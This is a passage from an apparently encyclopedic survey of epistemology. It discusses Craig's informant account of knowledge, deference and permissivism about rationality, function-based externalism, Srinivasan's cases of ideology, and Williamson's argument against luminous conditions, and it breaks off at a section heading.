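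This early concept, which Kusch and McKenna call protoknowledge, differs from our concept of knowledge. A lookout who doesn't speak your language is no use to you as an informant, but he surely knows whether the tiger is coming. Craig therefore adds a second stage, "objectivisation", in which the concept becomes less dependent on one inquirer's situation. Because other people come looking for informants, each person starts to ask whether she would be a good one herself. People also recommend informants to one another, and the more people a recommendation has to serve, the more reliable the informant must be, since some of those people will have a lot at stake. A recommendation can then lead you to trust someone whose reliability you would not have noticed yourself. Finally, people act in groups, and often want someone in the group to have information they don't want to obtain themselves.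 Craig, for example, is glad that some people know how to dismantle a nuclear missile, and does not care whether their teachers would be willing to teach him too.

The result is the idea of someone who would be a good informant whatever the inquirer's circumstances. A very demanding inquirer would not rely on a lucky guess, which helps explain why nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Craig does not mean this as history, and people are still in the situation he starts from whenever they ask a stranger for directions.

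### Why an inquirer can do without the informant's reasons

Suppose a fisherman can tell when a storm is coming but has no idea how he does it. His neighbours have noticed that he stays ashore on the right days, so they have what they need, which is an accurate forecast and a way to recognise someone who will give them one. If their concept of a good informant also required him to cite reasons, they would rule him out and gain nothing. A concept formed to pick out good informants would therefore seem to be externalist, because whether it applied to the fisherman would depend on how likely he was to be right, which he may be unable to tell from his own point of view.

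An internalist can point out that inquirers often ask "How do you know?" and trust people who have a good answer. But asking for reasons is only one way to find out who is reliable, and checking their track record can work just as well. Craig uses this to explain why the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief is a good approximation, and similarly why reliabilism is appealing. The requirement that informants be recognisable concerns what the inquirer can detect, so it is not an internalist requirement, which would concern what the believer can detect.

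According to Kusch and McKenna, Craig has his favourites, but he mainly wants to explain why both internalist and externalist theories arise. He does not simply decide the dispute in favour of externalists. As Vasiliauskaitė describes it in *Epistemic Compatibilism* (2011), Craig's explanation starts with an inquirer who is assessing someone else, which is the externalist's standpoint. But people also assess themselves. An art expert who wonders whether to offer her opinion on a supposed Vermeer has to ask whether she is a good judge of Vermeers, and she can answer only from the information she has. Craig says this brings us "in the neighbourhood of internalism", but he sees no need to build self-assessment into the concept of knowledge.

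Vasiliauskaitė concludes that internalism and externalism are compatible within one concept. Craig's explanation seems to favour externalism more than that conclusion does. A traveller who wonders whether she is infectious can go only by her symptoms and test results, but whether she is infectious does not depend on what she can find out. Similarly, the art expert is asking about her own reliability, even though she has to answer from her own perspective. Craig has explained why internalism about knowledge is tempting without giving a reason to think it true.

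His account also suggests why Norman the clairvoyant is a difficult case. At first Norman is useless to the people around him, because although he is right, they have no way to tell that he is likely to be. As the concept becomes more objective, his reliability matters more and whether others can recognise it matters less, so there is more reason to say that he knows where the President is. If our concept keeps something from both stages, people should be somewhat inclined to say that Norman knows and somewhat inclined to deny it.

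### Whether this is what "knows" is for

Hannon gives the fullest recent development of Craig's idea in *What's the point of knowledge?* (2019). He argues that identifying reliable informants is vital to human survival and cooperation, and uses this to approach other problems about knowledge. He had already used it in *Fallibilism and the value of knowledge* (2014) to support fallibilism, the view that you can know something even if your evidence leaves some possibility of error.

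The purpose supports this view because if knowledge required certainty, nobody would know anything and people could not use the word "know" to pick anyone out. Objectivisation keeps raising the standard, because a recommended informant has to satisfy ever more demanding inquirers. Craig thinks it stops short of certainty because survival calls for action, and people cannot act without beliefs. Cassidy-Brinn makes a similar point about the concept of a dangerous mushroom. Any mushroom is dangerous if you eat several barrels of them, but people who called all mushrooms dangerous could no longer use the word to warn one another.

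But philosophers can agree about what the concept of knowledge is for and still disagree about what sort of concept would serve that purpose best. Suppose you have good but not conclusive evidence that Isla was at a party. You might offer yourself as an informant to a friend over lunch, but not to the police. Hannon and others have inferred that what "knows" means depends on how demanding the speaker's situation is. John MacFarlane argues from much the same story that the relevant standard is that of whoever assesses the claim later, since people could not remember which standard went with every claim they had heard. Kusch and McKenna think that each view has a plausible story to support it.

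Other philosophers doubt that people mainly use "knows" to pick out informants. Kappel proposes that they use it to mark that an inquiry has gone far enough. Krista Lawlor thinks that they use it to give assurance, and James Beebe thinks that they use it, among other things, to distinguish blameworthy from blameless behaviour. The choice matters because not all of these purposes support externalism. If the main purpose were to allocate blame, for example, internalists could use Schoenfield's argument about blame.

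Mikkel Gerken gives examples in which nobody seems to be looking for an informant. In one, two friends who already know that the Earth orbits the sun might remark that Galileo knew this in 1616. In another, Samson offers his wife Sally coffee by telling her that there is some in the pot. She has often told him that she hates coffee, and she reminds him by replying, "I know that there is coffee in the pot." Kusch and McKenna answer that Galileo would have been a good informant for people in 1616, and that Sally is conveying that she doesn't need an informant because she isn't interested in the coffee. These replies show that Craig can account for such remarks, but not that his proposed use is the main one. Kappel could just as easily say that Sally regards the question about the coffee as closed.

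Kusch and McKenna suggest preferring Craig's proposal to Kappel's because people can stop inquiring without having a general term for it, but they need a word to flag an informant for others. They admit that this may not convince everyone. Michael Williams thinks that people in Craig's imagined community could get the information they need without any word for knowledge. The woman who is worried about tigers can just ask the man in the tree. Williams thinks that people need the word only once they hold one another accountable for what they claim. Kusch and McKenna's point seems right where people recommend informants to one another. But they do that in the second stage of Craig's story, so if Williams is right about the first stage, the need for the word comes mainly from the second.

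Hilary Kornblith objects more radically that knowledge is a natural kind, like gold. People's uses for the word don't determine what knowledge is, he holds, just as their uses for gold don't determine what gold is. Animals know things without identifying good informants. He takes knowledge to be reliably produced true belief that helps a creature meet its biological needs. Kusch and McKenna respond that different sciences may need different kinds, and that sociologists study knowledge as whatever a group collectively accepts. Kornblith's account is itself externalist, so externalists about knowledge would lose little if he were right.

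Kusch and McKenna allow that "knows" may have several basic uses, none of which explains the others. They add that nobody had yet worked out a rival to Craig's account in enough detail for a fair comparison.

### Deferring to rational people

An internalist about rationality can accept everything Craig says, since she need not think that knowing something depends only on internal conditions. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* (2016), extend his idea to her subject. They propose that people call beliefs rational partly in order to pick out whose beliefs to adopt, and state the connection as a principle:

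Under the principle of **Deference**, you ought to satisfy this condition: if you judge that another person's belief that P is rational, and that you have no relevant evidence that she lacks, then you defer to her belief that P.

Deferring to someone's belief means adopting it as your own, not just respecting it. The clause about evidence is there because people can be rational but badly informed. A doctor who has just seen the test results may think her patient's optimism is rational without sharing it. Greco and Hedden also use "rational" to mean reasonable given the evidence, which requires more than consistency. Someone who ignores a strong forecast of rain and expects sunshine is being unreasonable, even if her beliefs are consistent.

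Like Dogramaci and Horowitz, they reject permissivism, and they use Deference to argue against it. Suppose two forecasters have the same evidence, and one is 60% confident of rain while the other is 80% confident. A permissivist may say that both are rational. But if both are rational and you have no relevant evidence that they lack, Deference requires you to be both 60% and 80% confident, which is impossible.

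A permissivist can reply that you do have extra evidence, because you know what both forecasters concluded and they may not know about each other. She might add that if they did know, they should settle on a shared figure. Greco and Hedden answer that this reply concedes a good deal to them, because it implies that only one response is rational once people share all their evidence, including evidence about one another's judgements. They acknowledge that it does not concede everything, since people who don't know they have reached different judgements might still rationally disagree.

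Greco and Hedden's other argument is that permissivists have no good reason to defer. Permissivists often say that rational people can differ in how they weigh a theory's simplicity against its explanatory power. Suppose a geologist will be 90% confident that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs if a rock sample contains iridium, and less confident otherwise. You know this and share the rest of her evidence, but you weigh it differently, and iridium would make you only 70% confident. Now you hear that she is 90% confident. All you have learned about the dinosaurs is that the sample contains iridium, so by your own standards you should be 70% confident. But if you think she is rational, deference requires you to be 90% confident. Greco and Hedden show that this kind of conflict can arise whenever you know that a rational expert's standards differ from yours.

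The permissivist could limit Deference to people who share your standards, as Schoenfield once proposed. Greco and Hedden object that this would break the link between rationality and deference, because you would defer neither to irrational people nor to rational people with different standards. If there is only one rational response to any evidence, the link holds, because anyone you judge rational is then an epistemic surrogate for you or, if your own standards are faulty, a better judge than you.

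### Norman and the demon victim as informants

Greco and Hedden do not apply Deference to the cases that divide internalists and externalists, but we can. We can't take the demon victim's word about his surroundings, but Deference doesn't imply that he is irrational. When he reports that there is a cup on the table, we don't believe him because we know about the demon and he doesn't. Since we have relevant evidence that he lacks, Deference doesn't require us to share his belief, even if we judge it rational. It also doesn't require us to judge it rational, so a reliabilist who calls him irrational complies with it too.

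By contrast, anyone who has read Norman's story can sensibly take his word that the President is in New York. This does not commit the reader to calling him rational, because Deference runs only from judging a belief rational to adopting it. People can also have good reason to adopt beliefs that someone else holds irrationally. If a gardener chooses her planting dates by astrology and the dates have always turned out well, her neighbours may do well to plant when she thinks they should.

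We could define deference more narrowly, so that relying on Norman counts as using an instrument, like a barometer, rather than deferring to him. Craig similarly distinguishes an informant from a mere source of information. On the narrower definition we would not defer to Norman, but this would not show that he is irrational, since we know about his reliability and he doesn't.

The principle is more convincing when applied to a stranger who meets Norman and knows nothing about his record. She has no relevant evidence that he lacks, and it would be unwise for her to believe him. So she should not judge that his belief is rational. Internalists can welcome this result, but reliabilists can accept it too. Reliabilists can say that the stranger has no idea whether Norman is rational, because she has no idea whether he is reliable, and so she should make no judgement.

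To decide between internalism and externalism, we would need a principle such as, perhaps, that a belief is rational if and only if some suitable inquirer ought to defer to it. The result would then depend on what the inquirer knows. If she knows how reliable everyone is, Norman's belief counts as rational and the demon victim's does not. If she has only the believer's own evidence, Norman's belief does not count as rational, and the victim's does so long as his evidence is how things seem to him. Choosing between these inquirers is much the same as choosing between externalism and internalism.

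### Permitted beliefs and required beliefs

Meacham argues in *Deference and Uniqueness* that Deference is not even a plausible principle. When permissivists call a belief rational, they mean that it is permitted. Deference requires you to hold a belief that you think is merely permitted, and you may well think that several incompatible beliefs are permitted. Suppose you have to bet on a fair coin at even odds, and you believe that one person in your situation is permitted to pick heads and another is permitted to pick tails. A parallel principle for choices would require you to pick both.

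A defender might answer that any permitted belief is also required, because the evidence never allows more than one response, but this is much of what Greco and Hedden were trying to prove. Meacham also complains that Deference assumes that only evidence affects what it is rational to believe. Many permissivists deny this, because they think a person's standards matter too. He adds that Greco and Hedden cannot object to limiting deference to people who share your standards, since they already limit it to people who have all your relevant evidence.

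Meacham proposes replacing their principle with **General Deference**. If you believe that someone is required to believe something, and that she is in the same position as you in every relevant respect or differs only by being better placed, you ought to believe it too. Under the same conditions, if you believe that she is permitted to believe something, you are permitted to believe it too. The same principles apply to choices. Meacham derives the part about people in the same position from the idea that rational people do not believe things they think they ought not to believe. The forecasters are no longer a problem, because if you think that each of their opinions is merely permitted, you need not adopt both.

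In their paper, Greco and Hedden deny that belief and choice are parallel. People do not generally adopt the preferences of others whom they consider rational. If you like vanilla, a rational friend's preference for chocolate gives you no reason to switch. This may be because truth is the same standard for everyone's beliefs, whereas good preferences vary with people's tastes. Meacham reports two further replies from correspondence. The first is that a rational person would have no preference between heads and tails, so there is only one rational response at the level of preferences. The second is that neither bet is permitted, which is hard to accept when the person has to choose one.

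A better defence would start from the purpose of the word "rational". If it only means "permitted", then learning that an expert's belief is rational does not settle whether you should adopt it, and the word is a poor tool for picking out whom to defer to. This would be a good argument against permissivism if the word had no other purpose. But Greco and Hedden allow that permissivists may want a notion of rationality for other purposes, such as marking beliefs that a person can defend from her own point of view. Many internalists want a notion of rationality for much the same purpose.

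General Deference does not help to decide between internalism and externalism either, because it leaves open which respects are relevant. An internalist can say that only internal conditions are relevant, while a reliabilist can include the reliability of a person's methods. The reliabilist will then say that the demon victim is worse placed than we are in reliability as well as in knowledge. Meacham also intends the principle only for standards that depend on how things look to the person concerned, and some externalists would deny that rationality is such a standard.

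Daoust (2017), in *Epistemic Uniqueness and the Practical Relevance of Epistemic Practices*, raises two more doubts about using trust to argue that there is only one rational response. Separate closed societies could settle on incompatible standards. Communities also sometimes encourage their members to use different methods, and permissivism may be the best explanation of this.

Schoenfield's challenge in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality* bears more on internalism. She asks how many yellow-bellied flying frogs you would have to see before believing that all flying frogs have yellow bellies. Your views about which ways of forming beliefs lead to the truth probably give you no reason to choose seventeen over sixteen. If rationality does require a particular number, its defenders need to explain why we should expect people who go by that number to have more accurate beliefs.

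Schoenfield's argument assumes internalism and that people can rationally be uncertain about what is rational. She says that if defenders of a single rational response could answer her only by giving up one of these assumptions, we would have learned something about what their view commits them to. A reliabilist could answer that the rational number is whichever one leads to the most accurate beliefs about frogs and similar things, even if nobody can tell which it is. An internalist cannot say this, because two people with the same experiences might live in worlds where different numbers work best.

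## Externalist purposes: producing knowledge and criticising social conditions

The reliabilist's answer about the frogs assumes that a standard can apply to people who cannot tell what it requires. Such standards are common outside epistemology. For example, a fluttering heart is beating badly whether or not anyone notices. Simion thinks the norms for belief are like this and derives them from the function of inquiry. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan (2020) uses externalist standards for a different purpose, to describe how oppression can cut people off from the truth.

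### From hearts to inquiry

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. In 1973 Larry Wright explained that this is because only the pumping helps explain why we have hearts. An **etiological function** is an effect that a thing or its predecessors had in the past and that helps explain why things of that kind still exist. On Simion's version, the effect must also have been beneficial, as pumping blood was to animals with hearts.

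A thing's function sets a standard for how it should work. Suppose a surgeon takes out a healthy heart and briefly connects it to a circuit of orange juice, an example Simion borrows from Graham. The heart isn't fulfilling its function, but nothing is wrong with it. A heart with a dagger in it is malfunctioning, even if a freak magnetic field keeps the blood moving. To function properly, a thing must work in the way that fulfils its function reliably enough in normal conditions, meaning conditions like those in which it acquired the function.

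Simion applies this to inquiry, which she takes to include everything from noticing things on a walk to telling other people the news. She argues that practices tend to aim at the most valuable goal people can usually achieve. The aim of driving, for example, is to reach your destination in a reasonable time, because teleporting there is impossible and stopping a mile short is less valuable. Knowledge is more valuable than a belief that is true by luck, and people acquire it easily, by opening their eyes or asking someone. Inquiry has produced knowledge in the past, and Simion thinks the value of that knowledge helps explain why people still inquire. She concludes that the main function of inquiry is to generate knowledge.

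The last part of this explanation is the most doubtful. Simion finds it plausible that our cognitive capacities persist because they help us survive, but true belief seems to be enough for survival. Someone who guesses correctly where the river is can drink from it. Simion points out that true beliefs are nearly always knowledge, but that doesn't show that producing knowledge is the function, since the heart nearly always thumps when it pumps and thumping isn't its function. Her better reply is that we should describe a function by the most valuable thing it contributes, as when we say that the heart pumps blood round the body rather than just that it pumps. This reply depends on knowledge being more valuable than true belief, which she says few philosophers have doubted since Plato. Whether the function is to produce knowledge or true belief hardly matters to the dispute between internalists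 and externalists, because both depend on how a belief is related to the world.

### Justified belief as proper functioning

Simion's account of justified belief follows in a few steps:

1. Inquiry has the function of generating knowledge.
2. Forming a belief is a move in inquiry, so the capacities people use to form beliefs share this function.
3. Anything with a function ought to work in the way that reliably fulfils it in normal conditions.
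4. A belief is justified if and only if epistemic norms permit it.
5. So a belief is justified, barring evidence against it, if and only if it comes from a properly functioning capacity that has the function of generating knowledge.

Simion also argues for the conclusion without using history. The capacities that produce our beliefs are for representing the world, and she holds that they succeed only when they generate knowledge. An obvious objection is that a true belief represents the world successfully even if it is true by luck. Simion replies with the example of a woman who knows Winston Churchill and, while dancing on a beach, happens to trace a line in the sand that looks like a caricature of him. The woman hasn't drawn Churchill, because only luck connects the line to him. So luck can prevent something from being a representation at all. But someone who guesses correctly that her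 train is late does represent it as late, so it's less clear that her belief fails in the way the line does.

The account gives the verdicts internalists want in both standard cases. The demon victim's beliefs are justified because his eyes and reasoning are working properly in hopeless conditions, like the heart pumping orange juice. Norman's beliefs are not justified, because his clairvoyance has no history of producing knowledge and so lacks that function. The account also distinguishes the demon victim from someone who relies on astrology through no fault of her own. Neither is to blame, but only the demon victim uses capacities with the right function. The account also seems to give the right result for Goldman's world of clairvoyance waves, where people's clairvoyance presumably has a history much like that of our eyesight.

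Simion agrees with internalists about Norman, but for a different reason, so her verdict may not last. She allows that a capacity can acquire a function quickly, for instance through learning. Suppose Norman has had his power for years, and his hunches have helped him so often that he has come to rely on them without ever noticing their record. His clairvoyance may then persist because it gets things right, and so acquire the function of producing knowledge, though he still has no idea that he is reliable. Simion could say that his early hunches were not knowledge. But she could not say this was because his clairvoyance still lacked that function, since the first eyes must also have produced knowledge before they had the function of doing so.

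Simion's view of evidence is externalist too. She imagines a detective, Dave, who finds the butler's bloody gloves, fingerprints on the murder weapon and written confession. The butler is Dave's friend, and Dave can't bring himself to form any beliefs that would implicate him. If a person's evidence were only what he knows, Dave would have no evidence against the butler. Simion says he has plenty, because he could easily learn these facts using capacities whose function is to generate knowledge. Many internalists could agree that Dave is at fault, since he seems to see the gloves and the confession. But they would disagree with her about a twin who hallucinates the gloves. She thinks the twin has less evidence than Dave, because there are no gloves for him to know about.

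### Entitlement and lifelong deception

Graham's theory starts from the same idea of function. Its central notion is entitlement, a term he takes from Tyler Burge. In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (2019), Graham explains that Burge uses the term for a kind of warrant, or justification in a broad sense, that a belief can have even if the believer has no reasons for it. Perceptual beliefs are the main example. According to Graham's *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), a belief has this status when it comes from a normally functioning process that has the etiological function of reliably forming true beliefs.

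The demon victim's beliefs meet this condition. In his later work Graham treats it as the first of several grades of warrant. The second grade also requires that the believer be in normal conditions, and the third that the belief be true as a result, so the victim's beliefs have only the first. Graham can therefore accept that externalists who deny that the victim is justified are right about the higher grades. Simion and Graham disagree about whether the function is to generate knowledge or reliably true beliefs, but they agree that the victim's beliefs have some genuine epistemic merit.

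These externalists disagree with internalists about a victim who has always lived in a demon world. If a creature's senses have deceived it from the start, they have never produced knowledge or reliably true beliefs, so they cannot persist because they produced them. The senses therefore lack that function, and the creature's beliefs are unjustified however closely its experiences resemble ours. Graham accepts the implication that if our own world turned out to have always been a demon world, our perceptual beliefs would have no warrant.

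Graham doubts that a brain could have been in a vat for its whole existence, but he has a more ordinary example. Natural selection can favour perception that is usually wrong. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is often wrong about danger, but bolting from the wind does it much less harm than ignoring a fox. Graham says that if such a perceptual state is unreliable even in normal conditions, it gives the rabbit no epistemic warrant to believe that danger is near, though the rabbit may have a practical warrant.

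| Believer | Is the method reliable where the believer is now? | Verdict of theories based on function | Usual internalist verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon victim whose senses used to work | No | Justified, at least to a basic grade | Justified |
| Victim whose senses have never worked | No | Not justified | Justified |
| Norman, when his power is new | Yes | Not justified | Not justified |
| People who perceive by clairvoyance waves | Yes | Justified | Depends on what their experiences are like |

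The second row shows that these theories are still externalist, because the two victims may be alike in everything they experience and how they reason, and differ only in their past.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would behave as Davidson does, but he has no history. It seems to follow that his heart isn't for pumping blood and his eyes aren't for seeing, and therefore that none of his beliefs is justified. Many people find this hard to accept because he seems just like Davidson in every internal respect.

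Graham replies that a thing can acquire functions without having ancestors. Trial and error preserves some of a creature's habits and eliminates others within its lifetime. A living body also continually rebuilds itself. The heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body repairs the heart, so the heart continues to exist because it has pumped blood. Swampman would therefore soon acquire functions. Simion similarly replies that Swampman can have justified beliefs as soon as he acquires the relevant concepts.

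Her mention of concepts matters because Davidson himself thought that nobody can have thoughts about trees without some past connection to trees. If he was right, Swampman at first has no beliefs, and so no unjustified ones. But if Swampman has beliefs from the beginning, the reply only shortens the time they lack justification, and one minute is long enough for a counterexample. Simion and Graham could say that intuitions about such a strange case carry little weight. That would be awkward, because theories of this kind are defended partly by their agreement with intuitions about clairvoyants and brains in vats, which are also strange.

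### Functions of faculties and purposes of concepts

Schafer and Dogramaci ask what people use judgements of rationality for, so their arguments depend on what those people can do. Nobody can usefully plan for situations she will never be able to tell apart, and there is little point in criticising someone who is already following the right rules. A faculty's function doesn't depend on what people can do with judgements of rationality. Simion thinks her three-year-old daughter can be justified in believing that there is milk in the fridge, even though the child cannot assess beliefs. Schoenfield asks what people will do when they try to follow a norm, but this question doesn't arise for Simion's norms, because capacities can comply with them without anyone trying.

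But a theory of this sort needs a further premise to imply anything about the word "justified". Simion supplies it with the fourth step of her derivation, which equates justified beliefs with permissible ones, and her view that the relevant norms come from the function of inquiry. Someone could accept everything she says about functions and still think that people use words like "justified" and "rational" for another purpose, and so apply them to different beliefs.

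The two kinds of argument can then appear to conflict. If the fisherman who senses storms without knowing how learned to do so by trial and error, his ability may well have the function of predicting storms correctly, and on Simion's account his belief is justified. For Dogramaci, he doesn't form beliefs the way everyone else does, and it is useful for people to call his belief irrational, at least until he notices his track record and can reason from it. Both verdicts can be true if "justified" means that his capacities are working as they should and "rational" means that he forms beliefs the way others do. The arguments conflict only if both are meant as accounts of the same concept.

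A defender of Simion could try to join the two kinds of argument by saying that people have the concept of justification to keep track of whether their faculties are working properly, just as they have the concept of health to keep track of whether their organs are. This claim would need its own defence, because people who want information, like Craig's inquirers, care whether a speaker is likely to be right, and a demon victim with properly functioning eyes is no use to them.

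### Radha and Nour

Srinivasan considers what our concept of justification is good for, with oppressed people in mind. One of her cases concerns Radha, who lives in rural India. Radha's husband regularly beats her and says it is her fault for not being obedient or caring enough. Her parents, elders and friends agree with him, and she has never heard anyone say otherwise. After thinking hard about it, she concludes that she deserves the beatings.

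Srinivasan argues that Radha's belief is not justified, although it is understandable and she is not to blame for it. The idea that men are entitled to dominate women has shaped what other people tell her, her feelings of shame and even her best efforts at reflection, so she has nothing left that could reliably lead her to the moral truth.

Radha resembles the demon victim. Both believe what all their evidence appears to support, and neither would discover the mistake by thinking more carefully. Srinivasan's counterpart to Norman is Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a friend's house and leaves convinced that her friend's father is racist. He is, and Nour detected subtle signs of it without being conscious of them, but she cannot say why she believes it. Srinivasan finds it intuitive that Nour's belief is justified. If Srinivasan is right, internalists who rely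 on intuitions about Norman and the demon victim have to explain why similar cases produce the opposite intuitions.

Srinivasan's own explanation is that Radha and Nour live under "bad ideology", a system of widespread false beliefs that helps to sustain oppression and is sustained by it. In judging such cases, people care less about how well someone has used the information she had than about whether the system has distorted her access to the truth. In Srinivasan's example, a housewife may do most of the housework both because she prefers to and because society expects it of women, but for some purposes only the second explanation is of interest. Externalism allows similar explanations of why a belief is or isn't justified.

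Srinivasan says that this is only a psychological explanation of our intuitions and not yet an argument for externalism, but that some views in metaepistemology would make it one. Pragmatists, among whom she counts Schafer and Daniel Greco, think the dispute between internalists and externalists has substance only if the two theories differ in their practical effects. The "ameliorative" approach, for which she cites Sally Haslanger, holds that we should choose the concept of justification that is most useful morally or politically. Both approaches would count it in externalism's favour if externalism lets us say that Nour knows something about her society and that ideology has deprived Radha of justification.

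Srinivasan's explanation may also weaken her appeal to intuition. She considers a variation in which Radha falsely believes that she deserves the last slice of cake, because her friends and family all say so and careful thought seems to confirm it. Srinivasan suspects that internalists would be more willing to call this belief justified than the original one. But Radha's connection to the truth could be equally poor in both cases, so if people judge the two cases differently, they are responding to the oppression and not to the poor connection. Since Srinivasan denies that justification depends on whether ideology is involved, she needs a reason to trust intuitions about the original case over intuitions about the cake case. She prefers her cases to the traditional ones because sexism and racism are common and brains in vats are not, but that reason doesn't help here, because situations like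 the cake case are common too.

Critics may suspect that political sympathy affects Srinivasan's verdicts. She tests this with the example of Thomas, who grows up among people who all think abortion is permissible. In the example, abortion is impermissible, and Thomas believes this because he is sensitive to the moral truth. Srinivasan herself thinks abortion is permissible, yet she finds it intuitive that Thomas's belief would be justified. This is some evidence that her verdicts don't just follow her politics, though it is the intuition of one philosopher who already accepts externalism.

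### Evaluation without guidance

Calling Radha's belief unjustified doesn't help her decide what to believe. Internalists often complain that externalism treats people like thermometers, which are accurate or inaccurate but cannot follow advice. Srinivasan replies that evaluation has purposes besides guiding and blaming people. Aristotle asked whether something was a good example of its kind, and thought that being a good citizen depends partly on circumstances outside the citizen's control. Marx compared societies with how they ought to be, but took little interest in what any individual should do or who was to blame. Similarly, the judgment that Radha's belief is unjustified describes her relation to the world. It also suggests a remedy. She would need to join other women in political discussion and action, because reflecting harder by herself would not be enough.

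However, a reliably formed belief can still be a product of oppression. Srinivasan considers a man who believes that his wife is submissive and whose treatment of her makes her so. His belief is reliably formed, and Srinivasan is inclined to accept that it is justified. She says that part of what is troubling about oppression is that it can produce justified beliefs. Her position is consistent, but it means that anyone who wants to expose the influence of ideology by calling beliefs "unjustified" will need more than an ordinary externalist standard.

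The usefulness of a concept also depends on who applies it. In another of Srinivasan's cases, Charles, a working-class man, becomes a fellow of an Oxford college and reports several classist incidents to its Master, who assures him that he is being oversensitive. If the Master were a reliabilist, he would say that Charles's belief is unjustified because Charles's sensitivity is unreliable. Srinivasan could answer that the Master would be misapplying reliabilism, whereas an internalist standard, even correctly applied, would count against Charles because someone he trusts has told him that he is unreliable. This would be an advantage of reliabilism if internalists had to give that verdict. But the other fellows call him "Chavvy Charles", and an internalist could think that what he has heard about this outweighs the Master's reassurance.

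### Whether these evaluations concern rationality

Internalists can agree that it is important to know how ideology affects people's access to the truth, but deny that this is a question about rationality. Schwarz, discussing Srinivasan's paper, says he can hear more than one sense of "justified", including one on which every true belief is justified. Srinivasan herself says that Radha's belief is reasonable by Radha's own lights. An internalist can say that this is what "rational" means, and that other words, such as "misled" and "indoctrinated", describe what society has done to her.

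Calling Radha rational may even strengthen the criticism of her society. If she had reasoned badly, some of the fault would seem to be hers, since better reasoning might have saved her. But if she reasoned well from what she was given, the fault lies with those who gave it to her. Political discussion would then help by giving her new testimony and experiences, which an internalist can count as new evidence.

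Nour's case is harder for the internalist. Srinivasan assumes that knowledge requires justification, so denying that Nour's belief is justified would mean denying that she knows. An internalist about rationality can reject that assumption and say that Nour knows her host is racist even if her belief isn't rational. But many people would also object to calling her irrational. Part of that intuition may arise because real people in Nour's position have often learned that such impressions of others tend to be right, which would give them evidence that Norman lacks. This explanation doesn't cover Srinivasan's exact case, in which Nour has no idea that her sensitivity works.

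Externalists may also disagree about Radha. Srinivasan holds that only true beliefs are justified, so she would say that neither Radha's belief nor the demon victim's is justified. On Simion's account, Radha's capacities for reasoning and for learning from others may be working properly in terrible conditions. If so, her belief is justified, as the demon victim's is. Simion could avoid this result if Radha's community trusts its elders about marriage because that trust keeps wives obedient, and not because it generates knowledge. The verdict would then depend on whether Radha is using a general capacity to learn from other people or a more specific habit of trusting her elders about marriage, and the idea of a function doesn't seem to settle which she is using.

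## Whether guidance requires conditions we can always detect

Srinivasan does not offer her verdict on Radha as advice to Radha, but Pollock and Schafer think people use judgements of rationality to guide their own beliefs. If they are right, rationality may seem to depend only on conditions people can always recognise, since nobody seems able to follow a rule without being able to tell when it applies. Moral philosophers often reason similarly. In *Action Guidance, Accessibility, and Subjective Permission*, Blumberg and Fritz (2024) report a general assumption that a subjective moral concept can guide people only if it is accessible to them. Internalists in epistemology have usually added that we have this kind of access to our own minds but not to the outside world.

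### From guidance to introspection

One aim of epistemology is to advise people on what to believe, as scientific methodology advises scientists on when to accept a hypothesis. Goldman, in *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, observes that this aim suggests an account of justification, on which a belief is justified just in case the rules of proper procedure prescribe it. He later named a conception of this kind "guidance-deontological", where "deontological" means having to do with duty. The argument that Goldman (1999), in *Internalism Exposed*, criticises runs roughly as follows:

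1. People have epistemic duties that should guide their beliefs, and a belief is justified if it conforms to them.
2. People can guide their beliefs by these duties only if they can readily know the facts that justify a belief.
3. The only such facts they can readily know are internal ones.
4. So only internal facts justify beliefs.

Goldman's main objection is to the third step. If people need to know certain facts to do their duty, any way of knowing them is enough. You can know by looking that the light is good, and from experience that your eyesight is reliable in good light. An internalist can exclude these facts only by requiring people to know the justifying facts by introspection, and the idea of guidance doesn't support that requirement.

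The requirement would also exclude too much. At any moment a person is conscious of very few of her beliefs, so if only conscious states can justify beliefs, hardly any of them are justified. If her memories also count, she may not be able to recall all the relevant ones at once. Whether her reasons support her conclusion also depends on logical and statistical relations that she may not be able to work out.

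An internalist can answer the main objection by insisting that guidance requires conditions we can detect in every situation. In ordinary surroundings, you can know that your eyesight is reliable. In a demon's world you can't, though you can still know how things look to you. On this version of the argument, only internal conditions meet the requirement. The argument then depends on there being luminous conditions, which we can detect whenever they hold, and Williamson argues that there are none of any interest.

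### The morning that slowly warms up

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson imagines someone who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays attention to how cold she feels. Divide the morning into milliseconds and consider three claims:

- **The facts:** She feels cold at dawn and does not feel cold at noon.
- **Luminosity:** Whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know that she does. Since she is paying attention, she does know it.
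- **Margin for error:** If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold a millisecond later.

These claims are inconsistent. She feels cold at dawn, so by Luminosity she knows it, and by Margin for error she still feels cold a millisecond later. By Luminosity she knows that too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that. If dawn is at six, repeating this reasoning about 21.6 million times implies that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot.

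Williamson rejects Luminosity. He defends Margin for error by pointing out that people cannot notice very small changes in how they feel. Suppose a woman feels cold now but will stop feeling cold in a millisecond. She will then be almost exactly as confident that she feels cold as she is now, but she will be wrong. Her belief now is too close to error to be reliable enough for knowledge. So there must be moments when she feels cold but is not in a position to know it. The same reasoning applies to any condition that people can gradually pass into or out of, including its seeming to them that something is so.

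The long chain of tiny steps resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. Williamson replies that his premise depends on people's limited ability to discriminate, not on the vagueness of "cold". Giving the word a precise boundary would not make a person any better at detecting when they crossed it.

Selim Berker raised a more serious objection in 2008. Margin for error assumes that she could still believe she feels cold a moment after the feeling has stopped. But perhaps feeling cold partly consists in being disposed to judge, when you pay attention, that you feel cold. In that case the judgement would stop when the feeling stopped. Her belief just before that moment would not be close to any false belief, and it could be knowledge.

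This is plausible for feeling cold, but it would not be enough for internalists. Srinivasan reports that even after careful thought she is sometimes unsure whether she is angry or merely annoyed. McAllister, in *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, points out that the traditional argument works only if people know both which mental states they are in and what those states support. But if your evidence makes rain 70% likely, surely that is not because you are disposed to judge that it does. So even if Berker is right about some feelings, not all the conditions that determine what it is rational to believe would be luminous.

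### Srinivasan's conclusion about norms

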